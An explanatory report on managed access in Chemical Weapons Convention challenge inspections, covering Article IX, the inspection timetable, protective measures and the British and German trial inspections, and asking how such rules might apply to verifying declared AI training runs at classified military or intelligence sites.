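# Managed access in chemical weapons inspections and its use at classified AI facilities

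## What is a challenge inspection, and what would it check at an AI site?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspectors to check that its members comply. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one member requests at a site in another member's territory because it suspects a violation. The site may well be a military base or a secret laboratory, so the treaty also provides for managed access, which is negotiated, limited access that protects unrelated secrets while the inspected state answers the suspicion. Researchers have begun to propose international rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and they face a similar difficulty because some of the computers those rules would cover may serve armed forces or intelligence agencies. No treaty currently provides for such inspections at AI sites.

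### What the treaty bans, and who checks

Under Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each member undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any that it has. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. The treaty has 193 members, according to the TASS article *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

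A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. They also include military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as keeping toxic rocket fuel for an air force. Inspectors therefore cannot conclude much from finding a dangerous substance on a military base until they also ask what it is for and whether the amount makes sense.

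All member states sit in the OPCW's Conference, which elects an Executive Council of 41 states. The inspectors work for the Technical Secretariat, which is led by a Director-General, and they may not take instructions from any government.

Inspectors start from what states declare. Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must report any chemical weapons it has, where they are, and any plant it has used to make them since 1946. It must also report on its civilian chemical industry, both then and every year after.

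### Routine inspections and challenge inspections

In a routine inspection, the OPCW checks a declared site against its declaration. It inspects weapons stores and destruction plants this way, as well as ordinary factories that handle chemicals of concern. The treaty sorts the listed chemicals into three schedules, with the tightest rules for Schedule 1. According to Singapore Customs, every declared Schedule 1 facility is open to routine inspection, while a plant that makes Schedule 3 chemicals is open to it only if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year. Singapore Customs also describes these visits as cooperative rather than investigative. DESNZ, the British energy department, tells companies that most but not all declared industrial facilities are eligible. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), the UK Government called on the organisation to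 restore 241 industry inspections.

A challenge inspection starts from an accusation and may go to any facility, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre. It complements the routine visits. The requesting state must name the site, identify the treaty provisions at stake and set out the information behind its concern. It sends the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General must then give the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team reaches the country.

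The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That requires 31 of the 41 members, and neither of the two states concerned may take part. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. This is unusual for an international body, where a few reluctant members can often block action by withholding consent.

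The Director-General chooses the team. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the team. The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The team reports the facts and its view of how much access and cooperation it got. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty. No state has requested such an inspection.

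The OPCW also investigates alleged use of chemical weapons, under separate rules. Its fact sheet *Three Types of Inspections* describes the common aim of inspections as checking that states' activities are consistent with the treaty's objectives and their own declarations.

### The conflict at a military site

Suppose one state requests a challenge inspection of another's munitions depot, which holds no chemical weapons but does hold a new missile whose range and guidance the army keeps secret. Inspectors who opened every crate in search of nerve agent would also learn a great deal about the missile. Any member state could therefore use challenge inspections as an easy way to spy if inspectors were allowed to see everything. But if the inspected state could refuse because the depot is secret, a secret depot would be the obvious place to keep chemical weapons.

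Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the inspected state to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, and to give the inspection team access so that it can establish the relevant facts. The state also has the right to protect sensitive installations, and confidential information "not related to this Convention". Managed access is the negotiation over how to satisfy both the state's duties and this right in a particular building, for instance by covering a missile.

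The arrangement assumes that the secret is separate from what inspectors need to check. That may not be true at an AI site, but it is true at the depot, where inspectors can find out whether there is nerve agent in the next room without learning how the missile steers.

### What a training run is

An AI model that writes text or computer code is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that produces these weights or develops an existing model further. A program gives the model a batch of data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired result, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. Anyone who copies the finished weights has most of what is needed to run the model, so developers guard the weights.

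Specialised chips do the arithmetic. For a large run, the operator links thousands of them into a cluster over a fast network. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters with their power supply and cooling. Compute is the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

In a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁸ per second. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it would use about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the twenty-ninth day.

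*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, calls compute use large-scale if it would keep thousands of high-end AI chips busy for several months. It suggests that policymakers set a precise threshold and revise it over time. A threshold defined by today's leading chips would become outdated, since consumer equipment may later have as much computing power as an industrial installation has now.

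A run also leaves logs, which can show which program ran on which chips, when it started and stopped, and how heavily the chips were used. Training programs usually save copies of the weights at intervals too, so that a breakdown does not wipe out weeks of work. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which an operator would declare the weights, training data, code, intermediate results and how fully the hardware was in use. That is nearly everything of value a developer owns, so Baker and colleagues want operators to submit it through technology that lets the checking party run agreed tests without seeing the contents.

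### What makes a facility classified

Governments classify information when they judge that its disclosure would harm national security, and they restrict it to people with the right clearance. In this report, a classified facility is a site that holds or handles such information, so the government controls who enters and what they bring in or take out. The CWC allows challenge inspections at any location, classified or not, and uses the term "sensitive installations" rather than "classified facilities".

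At an AI site, the secret might be the purpose of a model, the data (intercepted messages, for example), the weights, or how many chips an intelligence agency can call on. The site could be a bunker or a commercial data centre with one locked hall for a defence ministry. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who wanted only to know the size of one run could learn from the same records how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work.

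### An illustrative rule

Suppose states agreed to declare every training run above a compute threshold, and to let inspectors check whether a declared run at a military or intelligence site matched the state's description. States have not made such an agreement or settled on a threshold.

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, uses a similar case to test ideas from arms control. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and banning any such run that is undeclared or unmonitored. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories, and would ask for managed access when the evidence suggested a breach. The aim is for each country to know when the other is training a very large model, though neither would have to stop at a given level of capability. Daley assumes that both governments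 would want this and does not try to show it, so his article is not evidence that an agreement is near.

A compute threshold is also an imperfect proxy for what worries people. Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, and Daley notes that some models gain new abilities from extra computation when they answer a question, without any new training run. He defends the measure for the near term because a very large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. That seems a fair defence of using the threshold as a warning system, but it would be a much weaker defence of a treaty that promised to prevent dangerous models from being built.

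The check itself is easiest to see in an example. A defence ministry declares one run on 10,000 chips for 90 days, which produced a model that translates foreign documents. There are several ways for this to be false:

- The run lasted longer, or used more chips, than the ministry reported.
- The training data included material for a different purpose, such as planning cyberattacks.
- The weights that the ministry offers for checking belong to some other, smaller model.
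- The translation run never took place, and the entry accounts for chips that were busy with something else.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between whether a declaration is accurate and whether the declared activity obeys the rules. An operator might truthfully declare that it trained a model on prohibited data and hope that nobody notices. Under the illustrative rule, inspectors would check almost only accuracy, since the rule asks states to report their runs and does not limit what they train. An agreement that also banned certain data or required safety tests would give inspectors more to check and the inspected state more to worry about.

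The comparison with the munitions depot is weaker here. The inspected state could cover the missile without weakening its case because the missile was irrelevant to the chemical inspection, whereas the translation model is both the secret and the thing the inspectors have come to check. The CWC's list of protective measures includes covering computer systems and logging them off, which would barely hinder a chemical inspection but could leave an AI inspector with nothing to examine. A right to protect information unrelated to the agreement might not cover the declared run at all.

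### Declared runs and hidden sites

Checking a declared run is also a different job from finding a site that a state has never mentioned. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that its members declared, including those of Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013. Yet the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) described Syria's original declaration as inaccurate and incomplete, with important parts of the programme deliberately left out. In 2025, the organisation's experts visited four declared sites and 15 suspected ones in Syria.

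Syria had declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW suggests that over 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors and Syrian officials have since found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons, as The Times of Israel reported in *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The count of the declared stock did not cover undeclared weapons or sites, though none of this suggests that the count was wrong. The 2025 visits depended on a new government's cooperation, not on a challenge inspection.

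Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways a state might keep a large AI run out of its declarations. It might use a declared cluster for a job it does not report, or it might build a secret cluster. Inspecting a declared site can help detect unreported jobs there. If inspectors know how much calculation the site's chips could have done in a year, and the declared runs account for nearly all of it, the chips had little capacity left for another large run. This check cannot reveal a secret cluster elsewhere, so states would also need other sources, such as intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections that trace where chips have gone.

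A state that wants to cheat will presumably choose the route least likely to expose it, so strong checks on declared runs are less useful where hidden clusters are easy to keep. The state could also split a violation between sites. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a declared site and the same amount at a hidden one would each pass unnoticed but together exceed the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall threshold.

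Challenge inspections modelled on the CWC's would let a state demand access to a suspected AI data centre that its rival had never declared, but that state would have to know where to send the inspectors. With a declared run at a military site, the inspectors already know the location, and the dispute is about what the computers there did.

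## What may an inspected state hide, and what must it show?

The CWC's rules on managed access are in Article IX and in Part X of the Verification Annex, the treaty's detailed inspection rules. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out who may ask for a challenge inspection, what the inspected state must do and what it may protect. Part X adds 61 paragraphs of procedure. The US government explains both, paragraph by paragraph, in the same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The analysis helps explain what the negotiators meant by some odd phrases, but it is the reading of one party, which had its own military sites and constitution to protect.

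### Before the team arrives

A state that suspects another of violating the Convention can ask it for an explanation before requesting an inspection, either directly or through the Executive Council. The other state has 10 days to answer. Article IX encourages states to ask first but does not require it. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries discussed this choice. Many governments would take offence at an inspection request made without private talks, but a violator that was questioned first might use the time to remove evidence.

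The requesting state must explain its concern, although the *Article-by-Article Analysis* says it can withhold sensitive intelligence. Its request names the country and describes the size and type of site, but it need only give the exact location in time for the Director-General to pass it on 12 hours before the team arrives. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, by the three-quarters vote described earlier, so its time may run out before its members know which site is at issue. An inspected state with a seat on the Council will learn immediately that it is the target, possibly days before it learns where the inspectors want to go.

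Under the CWC, the state cannot refuse the inspection once the Council's time has passed, and can negotiate only over what the team sees. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* contrasts this with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which allowed a state to refuse a challenge inspection.

### The timetable

The table gives the deadlines for a site that the state has not declared. "Arrival" means the team's arrival at the point of entry, such as an airport.

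| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the Council receives the request | The Council votes to stop the inspection, or it goes ahead |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the inspected state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
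| 36 hours after arrival | The state has brought the team to the perimeter, and the inspectors start watching the exits |
| 72 hours after the team reaches the perimeter | Talks on the perimeter end |
| 108 hours after arrival | The state gives access inside the requested perimeter |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team returns to its base | The team submits a preliminary report |
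| 20 days after the inspection | The inspected state receives the draft final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The final report goes to the Director-General, who distributes it |

Suppose the team for the munitions depot lands at noon on a Monday. The state must respond to the requested perimeter by noon on Tuesday, bring the inspectors to the site by the end of Tuesday, and let them in by the end of Friday. If it uses all the time available, the inspection finishes at noon on the following Tuesday. Including the 12 hours' notice, the state can wait five full days after learning which site is under suspicion before admitting the first inspector.

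Much of that time is for arguing about the perimeter. The requesting state draws a line around the place it wants inspected. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the inspected state must give access inside the line, so without the 10-metre rule, a line drawn tightly around one building might force the state to let inspectors into it.

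The inspected state can propose a larger perimeter, which must contain the whole requested area and should stay close to it. The word "should" allows some latitude, and under the American interpretation the state can ultimately draw its line anywhere outside the requested one. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the state's proposed perimeter becomes final. Tucker says a state might want a larger perimeter to keep inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait and to give them more places to search later. A larger perimeter does not excuse the state from giving access to the area originally requested.

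Declared sites have a shorter timetable, since the state has already told the OPCW what they are. For most of them, the state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and open the site after a briefing and discussion of no more than three hours. The state must therefore give access within 27 hours of the team's arrival, instead of 108.

Tucker reports that the US Department of Defense believes a state with an undeclared site has an absolute right to the full 108 hours, and that this view is controversial. The workshop summary calls the period both a right and a guideline. A state can have legitimate reasons for needing several days, such as finding out who owns the site, obtaining a usable map and securing secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

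But the wording does not support an absolute right. Paragraph 39, as given on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires access "as soon as possible" and within 108 hours at the latest. Article IX also gives the requesting state a right to have the inspection conducted "without delay". Even the American analysis describes paragraph 39 as a time limit. A state that was ready after 60 hours but withheld access for another 48 would have trouble showing that it had acted as soon as possible.

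An inspected state might be able to delay access even after the perimeter is agreed. In the workshop's fictional case, the two sides agreed on the perimeter 28 hours after the first inspectors arrived, and the whole team was near the site by hour 33. The inspected state nevertheless announced that the inspection would begin at hour 108, leaving the inspectors outside for 75 hours. They had no way to force entry, but they could have recorded the delay in their report, and other states could have drawn conclusions from it.

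The 84-hour limit also favours the state. The hours run day and night, and the limit can be extended only if the inspected state agrees. Time spent looking for a key or debating access to a locked room therefore reduces the time left for inspection.

### Watching the exits

A state could use a five-day wait to remove evidence, so paragraphs 23 to 31 provide for monitoring of the exits. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the state must begin recording all vehicles that leave the requested perimeter by land, air or water. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or video, or use chemical detection equipment supplied by the team. It can also let a few inspectors travel ahead and do the recording themselves. According to Tucker, the OPCW considers a state's monitoring of its own exits not credible, so a state with nothing to hide has good reason to let the inspectors travel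 ahead.

The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They can log, photograph and film traffic at the exits, and go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there. They must work within a 50-metre-wide band around the outside, where they may also use monitoring instruments and take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples without the state's permission. They need the state's agreement to use sensors at the exits, select vehicles at random or take samples as part of the exit checks.

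The inspectors may also examine departing traffic, but only under managed access. For example, the state can cover a secret load on a lorry, but must then try to show that the lorry is carrying nothing connected with the suspected violation. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* says that US negotiators insisted on the words "vehicular traffic" rather than "vehicles" so that inspectors would not have a right to search every vehicle.

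Inspectors may not search people or vehicles entering the site, nor may they search people or personal passenger vehicles leaving it. The United States interprets "personal passenger vehicles" to include privately owned cars, small trucks and recreational vehicles, but not government, military or commercial vehicles. The checks also may not unreasonably hamper the site's normal work.

These rules are much better at stopping a tanker of nerve agent than a folder of production records. Tucker notes that staff could, at least in theory, drive incriminating documents out in their own cars. A lorry could also leave unrecorded for a full day at the start, because the state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands and has another 12 hours before it must record anything.

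### What the state may cover

Paragraph 48 lists seven ways the state can protect sensitive installations and unrelated secrets inside the perimeter. The examples here are hypothetical and show how the munitions depot might use these methods to protect its new missile.

- Removing sensitive papers from offices. Staff lock the missile's deployment plans in a safe before the inspectors come through.
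- Shrouding displays, stores and equipment. Soldiers hang a sheet over a wall map and put a tarpaulin over the missile.
- Shrouding sensitive pieces of equipment, such as computers and electronics. A cover hides the layout of the rack on which technicians test the guidance system.
- Logging off computers and turning off devices that display data. An inspector can then walk through the control room without reading the missile's test results.
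- Restricting sample analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's schedules, or of the substances they break down into. A wipe from the floor could reveal a listed nerve agent without giving away the composition of the missile's fuel.
- Using random selective access. The state asks inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of the rooms and contents within a building. At the depot, they might open eight of 40 bunkers.
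- Admitting only individual inspectors to certain places, in exceptional cases. One inspector walks through the missile workshop while the others wait at the door.

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the list contains measures that the negotiating states considered normal and reasonable, but a state may use others. The treaty does not define "sensitive installation", so the state can interpret the term broadly.

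Some of these measures barely hinder inspectors, who don't need the missile's deployment plans to look for nerve agent. Restricted sampling hinders them more. The OPCW's portable laboratory uses "blinding software", which withholds part of the result. Tucker describes five levels of blinding. At the strictest, the software reports only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, without naming it. The chemist cannot tell whether the match is exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working.

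The software also does not report chemicals outside the schedules, although the treaty bans any toxic chemical held as a weapon. A state that had developed a new agent could therefore pass the test even if the sample contained it. Tucker suggests that inspectors instead offer to do the full analysis while the state's representatives watch. That would reassure the state about how its sample was handled, but the inspectors would still see the whole result, which may be what the state wants to avoid.

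Random selection is more likely to expose a violation when the evidence is spread across many bunkers. If 10 of the depot's 40 bunkers held chemical shells and inspectors opened eight at random, the chance of missing all the shells would be 30/40 × 29/39 × … × 23/33, or about 8 per cent. The state could keep 32 bunkers closed, and inspectors would still have a 92 per cent chance of finding shells. If the state had put all the shells in one bunker, that chance would fall to 20 per cent.

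In the workshop's fictional case, the state let inspectors see five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random. If one room had contained the illegal work, the inspectors would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. On the way out, the team leader asked to see what looked like a high-security area, but the state refused because those rooms had not been selected. Some participants thought this was an inappropriate use of random selection, which works best on buildings that look alike and have the same purpose, such as storage bunkers. Several said that the team should first have walked through the whole laboratory with the doors open and then picked five rooms to examine closely.

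### What the state owes in return

Paragraph 41 requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and protections for property. In the United States, for example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gives a facility four hours to consent before it helps the Justice Department seek a warrant. These constitutional limits mainly protect private owners and would be weak grounds for keeping inspectors out of an army depot. The army would rely on the paragraph's next sentence, which lets the state take the measures necessary to protect national security.

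The same paragraph forbids a state to use either protection to conceal a violation, but inspectors may have no way to apply this rule. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* says that the state must have a legitimate reason for invoking the protections but does not have to give that reason. If an officer says only that a hall is closed for national security, the inspectors cannot test whether this is true, because the evidence is in the hall.

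Inspectors who are denied full access can ask for another way to resolve the suspicion. Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access to places, activities or information must make every reasonable effort to provide one. Under Article IX, it must also consult the team and try to agree on how to establish the facts. If the state closes a hall to inspectors, for example, it might offer delivery records, interviews with the staff and samples from the drains.

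An alternative is useful only if it addresses the same suspicion. The fictional state refused to let inspectors sample some drums that appeared to contain chemical waste. It instead let them sample the outflow of the site's waste-treatment plant, provided they used blinding software, and they found no Schedule 1 chemicals. But the plant also treated waste from other factories, and a chemical still in a drum would not have reached the outflow, so the sampling provided little evidence about the drums.

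Paragraph 49 requires the state to make every reasonable effort to show that any object, building, container or vehicle it has covered or not fully opened is not used for purposes related to the suspicion. Paragraph 50 suggests lifting part of a cover, if the state is willing, or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. At the depot, soldiers might raise one end of the tarpaulin far enough to show a tail fin. This would help if the suspicion concerned drums of liquid. If it concerned chemical warheads, the inspectors would still need evidence about the end that remained covered.

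Neither duty guarantees that inspectors will get an answer. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that paragraph 49 requires reasonable efforts, not proof. An honest state could make every reasonable effort and still leave the inspectors uncertain. This is a weakness of managed access, but an unconditional duty to prove innocence would have removed much of the protection for secrets.

In their report, the inspectors describe what remains uncertain. They must record the facts and the degree of access and cooperation and, under paragraph 59, assess how far that access and cooperation allowed them to do their job. A state that refuses to open a building cannot keep that refusal out of the report. Under Acts Online's *General Rules of Verification*, the inspectors meet the state's representatives before leaving to clear up ambiguities and give them preliminary findings in writing. The state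 later sees the draft report and can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat should adopt the state's proposed changes where possible, but it decides whether to do so.

The final report goes to all member states, and the Council's review also covers any concern that the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council finds abuse, it must consider whether that state should pay some of the inspection's cost. The United States reads the treaty as not requiring the Council to rule on whether the inspected state violated it. Some developing countries wanted an international body to decide, while the United States and others wanted each state to judge for itself, and the negotiators settled on wording that both sides could accept.

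### Who decides when the two sides disagree

Suppose a state has covered a missile with a tarpaulin and refuses the inspectors' request to remove it. According to the workshop summary in Tucker, the state can use a managed-access technique only if the inspection team agrees to it. If that is correct, the inspectors can veto the tarpaulin and the state must remove it.

Parts of the treaty support this. Under paragraphs 38 and 47, the two sides negotiate the extent of access to each place, which suggests that neither can decide it alone. Paragraph 46 requires the team to consider the state's proposed changes to the inspection plan, which suggests that the team can reject them.

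But paragraph 48 gives the state "the right to take measures" without requiring the team's consent. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, goes further. It lets states take the measures "they deem necessary", provided they meet their obligations to demonstrate compliance, and requires inspectors to "fully respect" procedures for protecting secrets. The rules for routine visits to ordinary chemical plants also refer to the state's "right to manage access" (Acts Online, *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in accordance with Article VI*).

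The negotiators could have given inspectors a stronger right of access, as they did for investigations of alleged chemical weapons use. In those investigations, the team has a right of access to all areas that the attack could have affected and need only consult the state, according to Acts Online's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. Part X gives no comparable right inside a building. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* even says that everything the team does inside the perimeter needs the state's agreement, including interviews, photographs, sampling and the inspection of documents, and that the state can deny access to individual buildings. The US government had an interest in this reading, but the text supports it on this point.

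The workshop's claim is therefore wrong if it means that inspectors can forbid a protective measure. It has some merit if it means only that inspectors, who must leave the tarpaulin in place, do not have to accept that the state has met its duty to show what is underneath. They can suggest lifting a corner, ask for other evidence, and report that the state's offer did not resolve the suspicion.

The treaty also lets the state protect only secrets that are unrelated to chemical weapons, but it does not say who decides during an inspection whether a secret is unrelated. If the state and the inspectors cannot agree on the perimeter, the state's proposed perimeter applies after 72 hours, but the treaty has no such rule for a locked door. The state controls the door, so it stays shut during the dispute. Other governments can argue afterwards that the state broke the treaty by keeping it shut,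 and the inspectors' report would be their main evidence.

### Secrecy and the observer

The state may be less inclined to cover things if it trusts the inspectors to keep what they see confidential. Under Part X, they must use the least intrusive methods that will work and ignore matters clearly unrelated to the suspicion. They may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The Confidentiality Annex forbids them to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave the OPCW. They also sign individual secrecy agreements, which last for their employment and five years afterwards. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one facility can stay locked up there.

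If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate promptly. He can discipline staff who broke the rules and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation, and OPCW's *Recommendations for Procedures to Be Followed in Case of Breaches* (2019) covers how to handle such cases. But the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. If a rival government learns how a missile steers, none of these measures can undo the leak, so a cautious state will still cover sensitive equipment.

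The observer is a more obvious worry. Observers work for the requesting state and, as Tucker points out, do not have the inspectors' obligation to protect sensitive information. The requesting state can send one of its own nationals or someone from a third country. The inspected state should normally accept the observer, but it can refuse, and the final report will then record the refusal.

Part X gives the observer a fairly small role. The observer can go to the perimeter with the team, but gets only as much access inside as the inspected state allows. The observer can recommend that the inspectors look at a particular building, and they decide whether to do so. These recommendations can be useful because the formal request may have left out intelligence that the observer can pass on privately.

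Throughout the inspection, the team must keep the observer informed of its findings, and the observer has the right to communicate with the requesting state's embassy. The inspected state must provide the means of communication.

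## What happened when managed access was tried at secret sites?

No state has requested a challenge inspection, so governments have learned about managed access from practice inspections. Several sent mock inspection teams into their own military sites, often while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. The British let one team into bunkers that held nuclear weapons.

### From "any time, any place" to negotiated access

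In 1984 the US Vice-President, George Bush, took a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where states were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The draft would have let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and the inspected state could not have refused. Smithson recalls in *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 essay on the eventual treaty's first two years, that this shocked other governments. Until then, states had monitored arms control agreements from a distance, with satellites and other intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union did not begin even routine inspections of each other's missile sites until 1988.

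A right to inspect anything would also have applied to the secret sites of the states that wanted it. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), who was technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, lists a nuclear missile assembly plant, a communications facility and a military command complex among the places a rival might name. Even if a site's existence was classified, he writes, its owner could not plausibly deny it once someone had asked to inspect the site.

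Negotiators spent years reworking the idea. William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, told the British Parliament that the current version drew largely on a British proposal of 1986 but that the detailed procedures still needed much work, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. By August 1990 the negotiators had agreed to use the term "inspection on request", which sounded less like an accusation, though the final treaty went back to "challenge inspection". In October 1991 the chairman of the chemical weapons committee put forward a four-page text, the Conference on Disarmament's *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991), as a basis for further drafting.

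The treaty of 1993 kept the American ban on refusing an inspection, but inspectors have to negotiate over what they see inside the perimeter.

### The six British trials

The Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office carried out six practice challenge inspections at government-owned sites over two years. According to Hansard (1990), Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, told Parliament that the ministries wanted to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its secrets, particularly at sensitive sites, and to draw lessons for the talks in Geneva. Waldegrave had presented a paper on the work in Geneva in June 1989 and believed that no other country had yet attempted such work, according to Hansard (1989). The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) gave negotiators an analysis of the results in July 1990.

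Cooper admits that the early trials frustrated inspectors. The hosts conceded access little by little, and the inspectors were especially frustrated when they finally got into a building and found it empty. Having fought to get in, they suspected their hosts more than before and demanded more access elsewhere, even though an empty building should have been good news for both sides.

The British devised random selective access to avoid these disputes. They used it at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, where the hosts invited the inspectors to choose 20 per cent of the visible bunkers in a heavily secured area. Some of the bunkers they chose contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited while staff went into the chosen bunkers to cover certain features, and the staff went through checks to show that they were not removing anything.

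In Cooper's view, this gave the inspectors the initiative and prevented them from learning what the whole station held. He also argues that, because nobody could have predicted which bunkers they would choose, it showed them that none of the bunkers contained chemical weapons. That claim is too strong. As at the munitions depot, inspectors who opened 20 per cent of the bunkers would miss a single bunker of chemical shells four times out of five. The risk of discovery might well deter a state from keeping shells in many bunkers, but the inspectors still knew little about any bunker they had not opened.

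They could not be certain about the bunkers they did open either, because the weapons were partly covered and they had no portable equipment, such as X-ray or ultrasonic devices, to examine a munition without opening it. Cooper says such equipment would have made it rather simple to show that the payloads were not chemical. He may be right, but this trial did not test it.

At another site, staff designed, developed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about 40 zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the internal walls, and let the inspectors enter up to 20 per cent of them, or about eight. Within the chosen zones, the hosts covered a lot of equipment, on the principle that each covered object or area was too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. They divided some very sensitive zones again and let the inspectors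 choose again among the smaller parts. Cooper does not give the percentage for this second choice. If it was also 20 per cent, the inspectors had a 4 per cent chance of seeing any given part of such a zone.

One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist who was there to look for clues, but according to Cooper, the team still could not work out what the building was for, or what types and quantities of material people handled there. This is fairly good evidence that the measures protected the secret.

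The evidence on compliance is weaker. The hosts drew the zones, and a dishonest host could draw them so that everything incriminating fell into one or two of them. Whether a covered object is too small to matter also depends on what the inspectors suspect, since a sheet too small to hide a production line might easily hide a few shells.

Cooper puts much of the success down to preparation. He advises hosts to decide, before inspectors arrive, on the smallest part of a missile, aircraft or room that they must hide. They can begin with a more restrictive offer, which may be enough, and allow more access until they reach that limit. He also recommends being helpful, partly because satisfied inspectors leave sooner and so are likely to learn less. A drawback of starting with a restrictive offer is that inspectors who know the method will expect a better one to follow.

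John Walker of the Foreign Office presented the British lessons at the 2002 workshop in Washington that Tucker describes. He said that owners can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if they prepare the site carefully. He advised hosts to find the right answer to a question rather than give an incomplete one, and to be as open as possible wherever they had no particular secret to protect. In some trials, however, the hosts seemed so helpful that the inspectors suspected the hosts of steering them.

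Walker also advised inspectors to visit only the places relevant to the suspicion, look for evidence to corroborate what the host tells them, follow paper trails, and not let the use of equipment dominate the mission.

The British trials suggest that a host can always offer inspectors something, but it may not resolve the suspicion that brought them. The "some form of access" he describes could be only a look from the doorway.

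In 1990 Cooper described random selection, shrouding, locking away papers, logging off computers and turning off displays. These methods make up most of the protective measures later listed in the treaty, so states agreed to techniques that at least one government had already tried at its nuclear weapons sites.

### Trials in Germany and elsewhere

West Germany held a trial inspection in August 1989 at an air force ammunition depot that covered about 150 hectares and had some 35 ammunition stores and service buildings. According to the Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990), the five inspectors relied mainly on "secondary indicators", which are indirect signs that a site makes or stores chemical weapons. For example, a depot without rescue facilities is unlikely to hold nerve agent. The inspectors looked at what the staff wore, how the depot treated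 liquid waste and whether any vegetation was stunted. They also checked the medical station, the workshops and the scrapyard.

The inspectors were surprised by how much they could tell from the administrative area before they had seen any ammunition. They asked the depot's officers questions in quick succession and treated the officers' reactions as evidence too. The government escort refused to answer questions about manpower and guards, saying these were unrelated to chemical weapons.

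In the ammunition area, the team examined a repair unit, a goods depot and just two ammunition stores. Some of the ammunition was in sealed containers, which the inspectors could not have examined without damaging the seals. The team stopped after about six hours because it did not expect to learn anything else significant. West Germany concluded that inspectors could dispel a suspicion about such a depot "with sufficient certainty" and without learning sensitive information.

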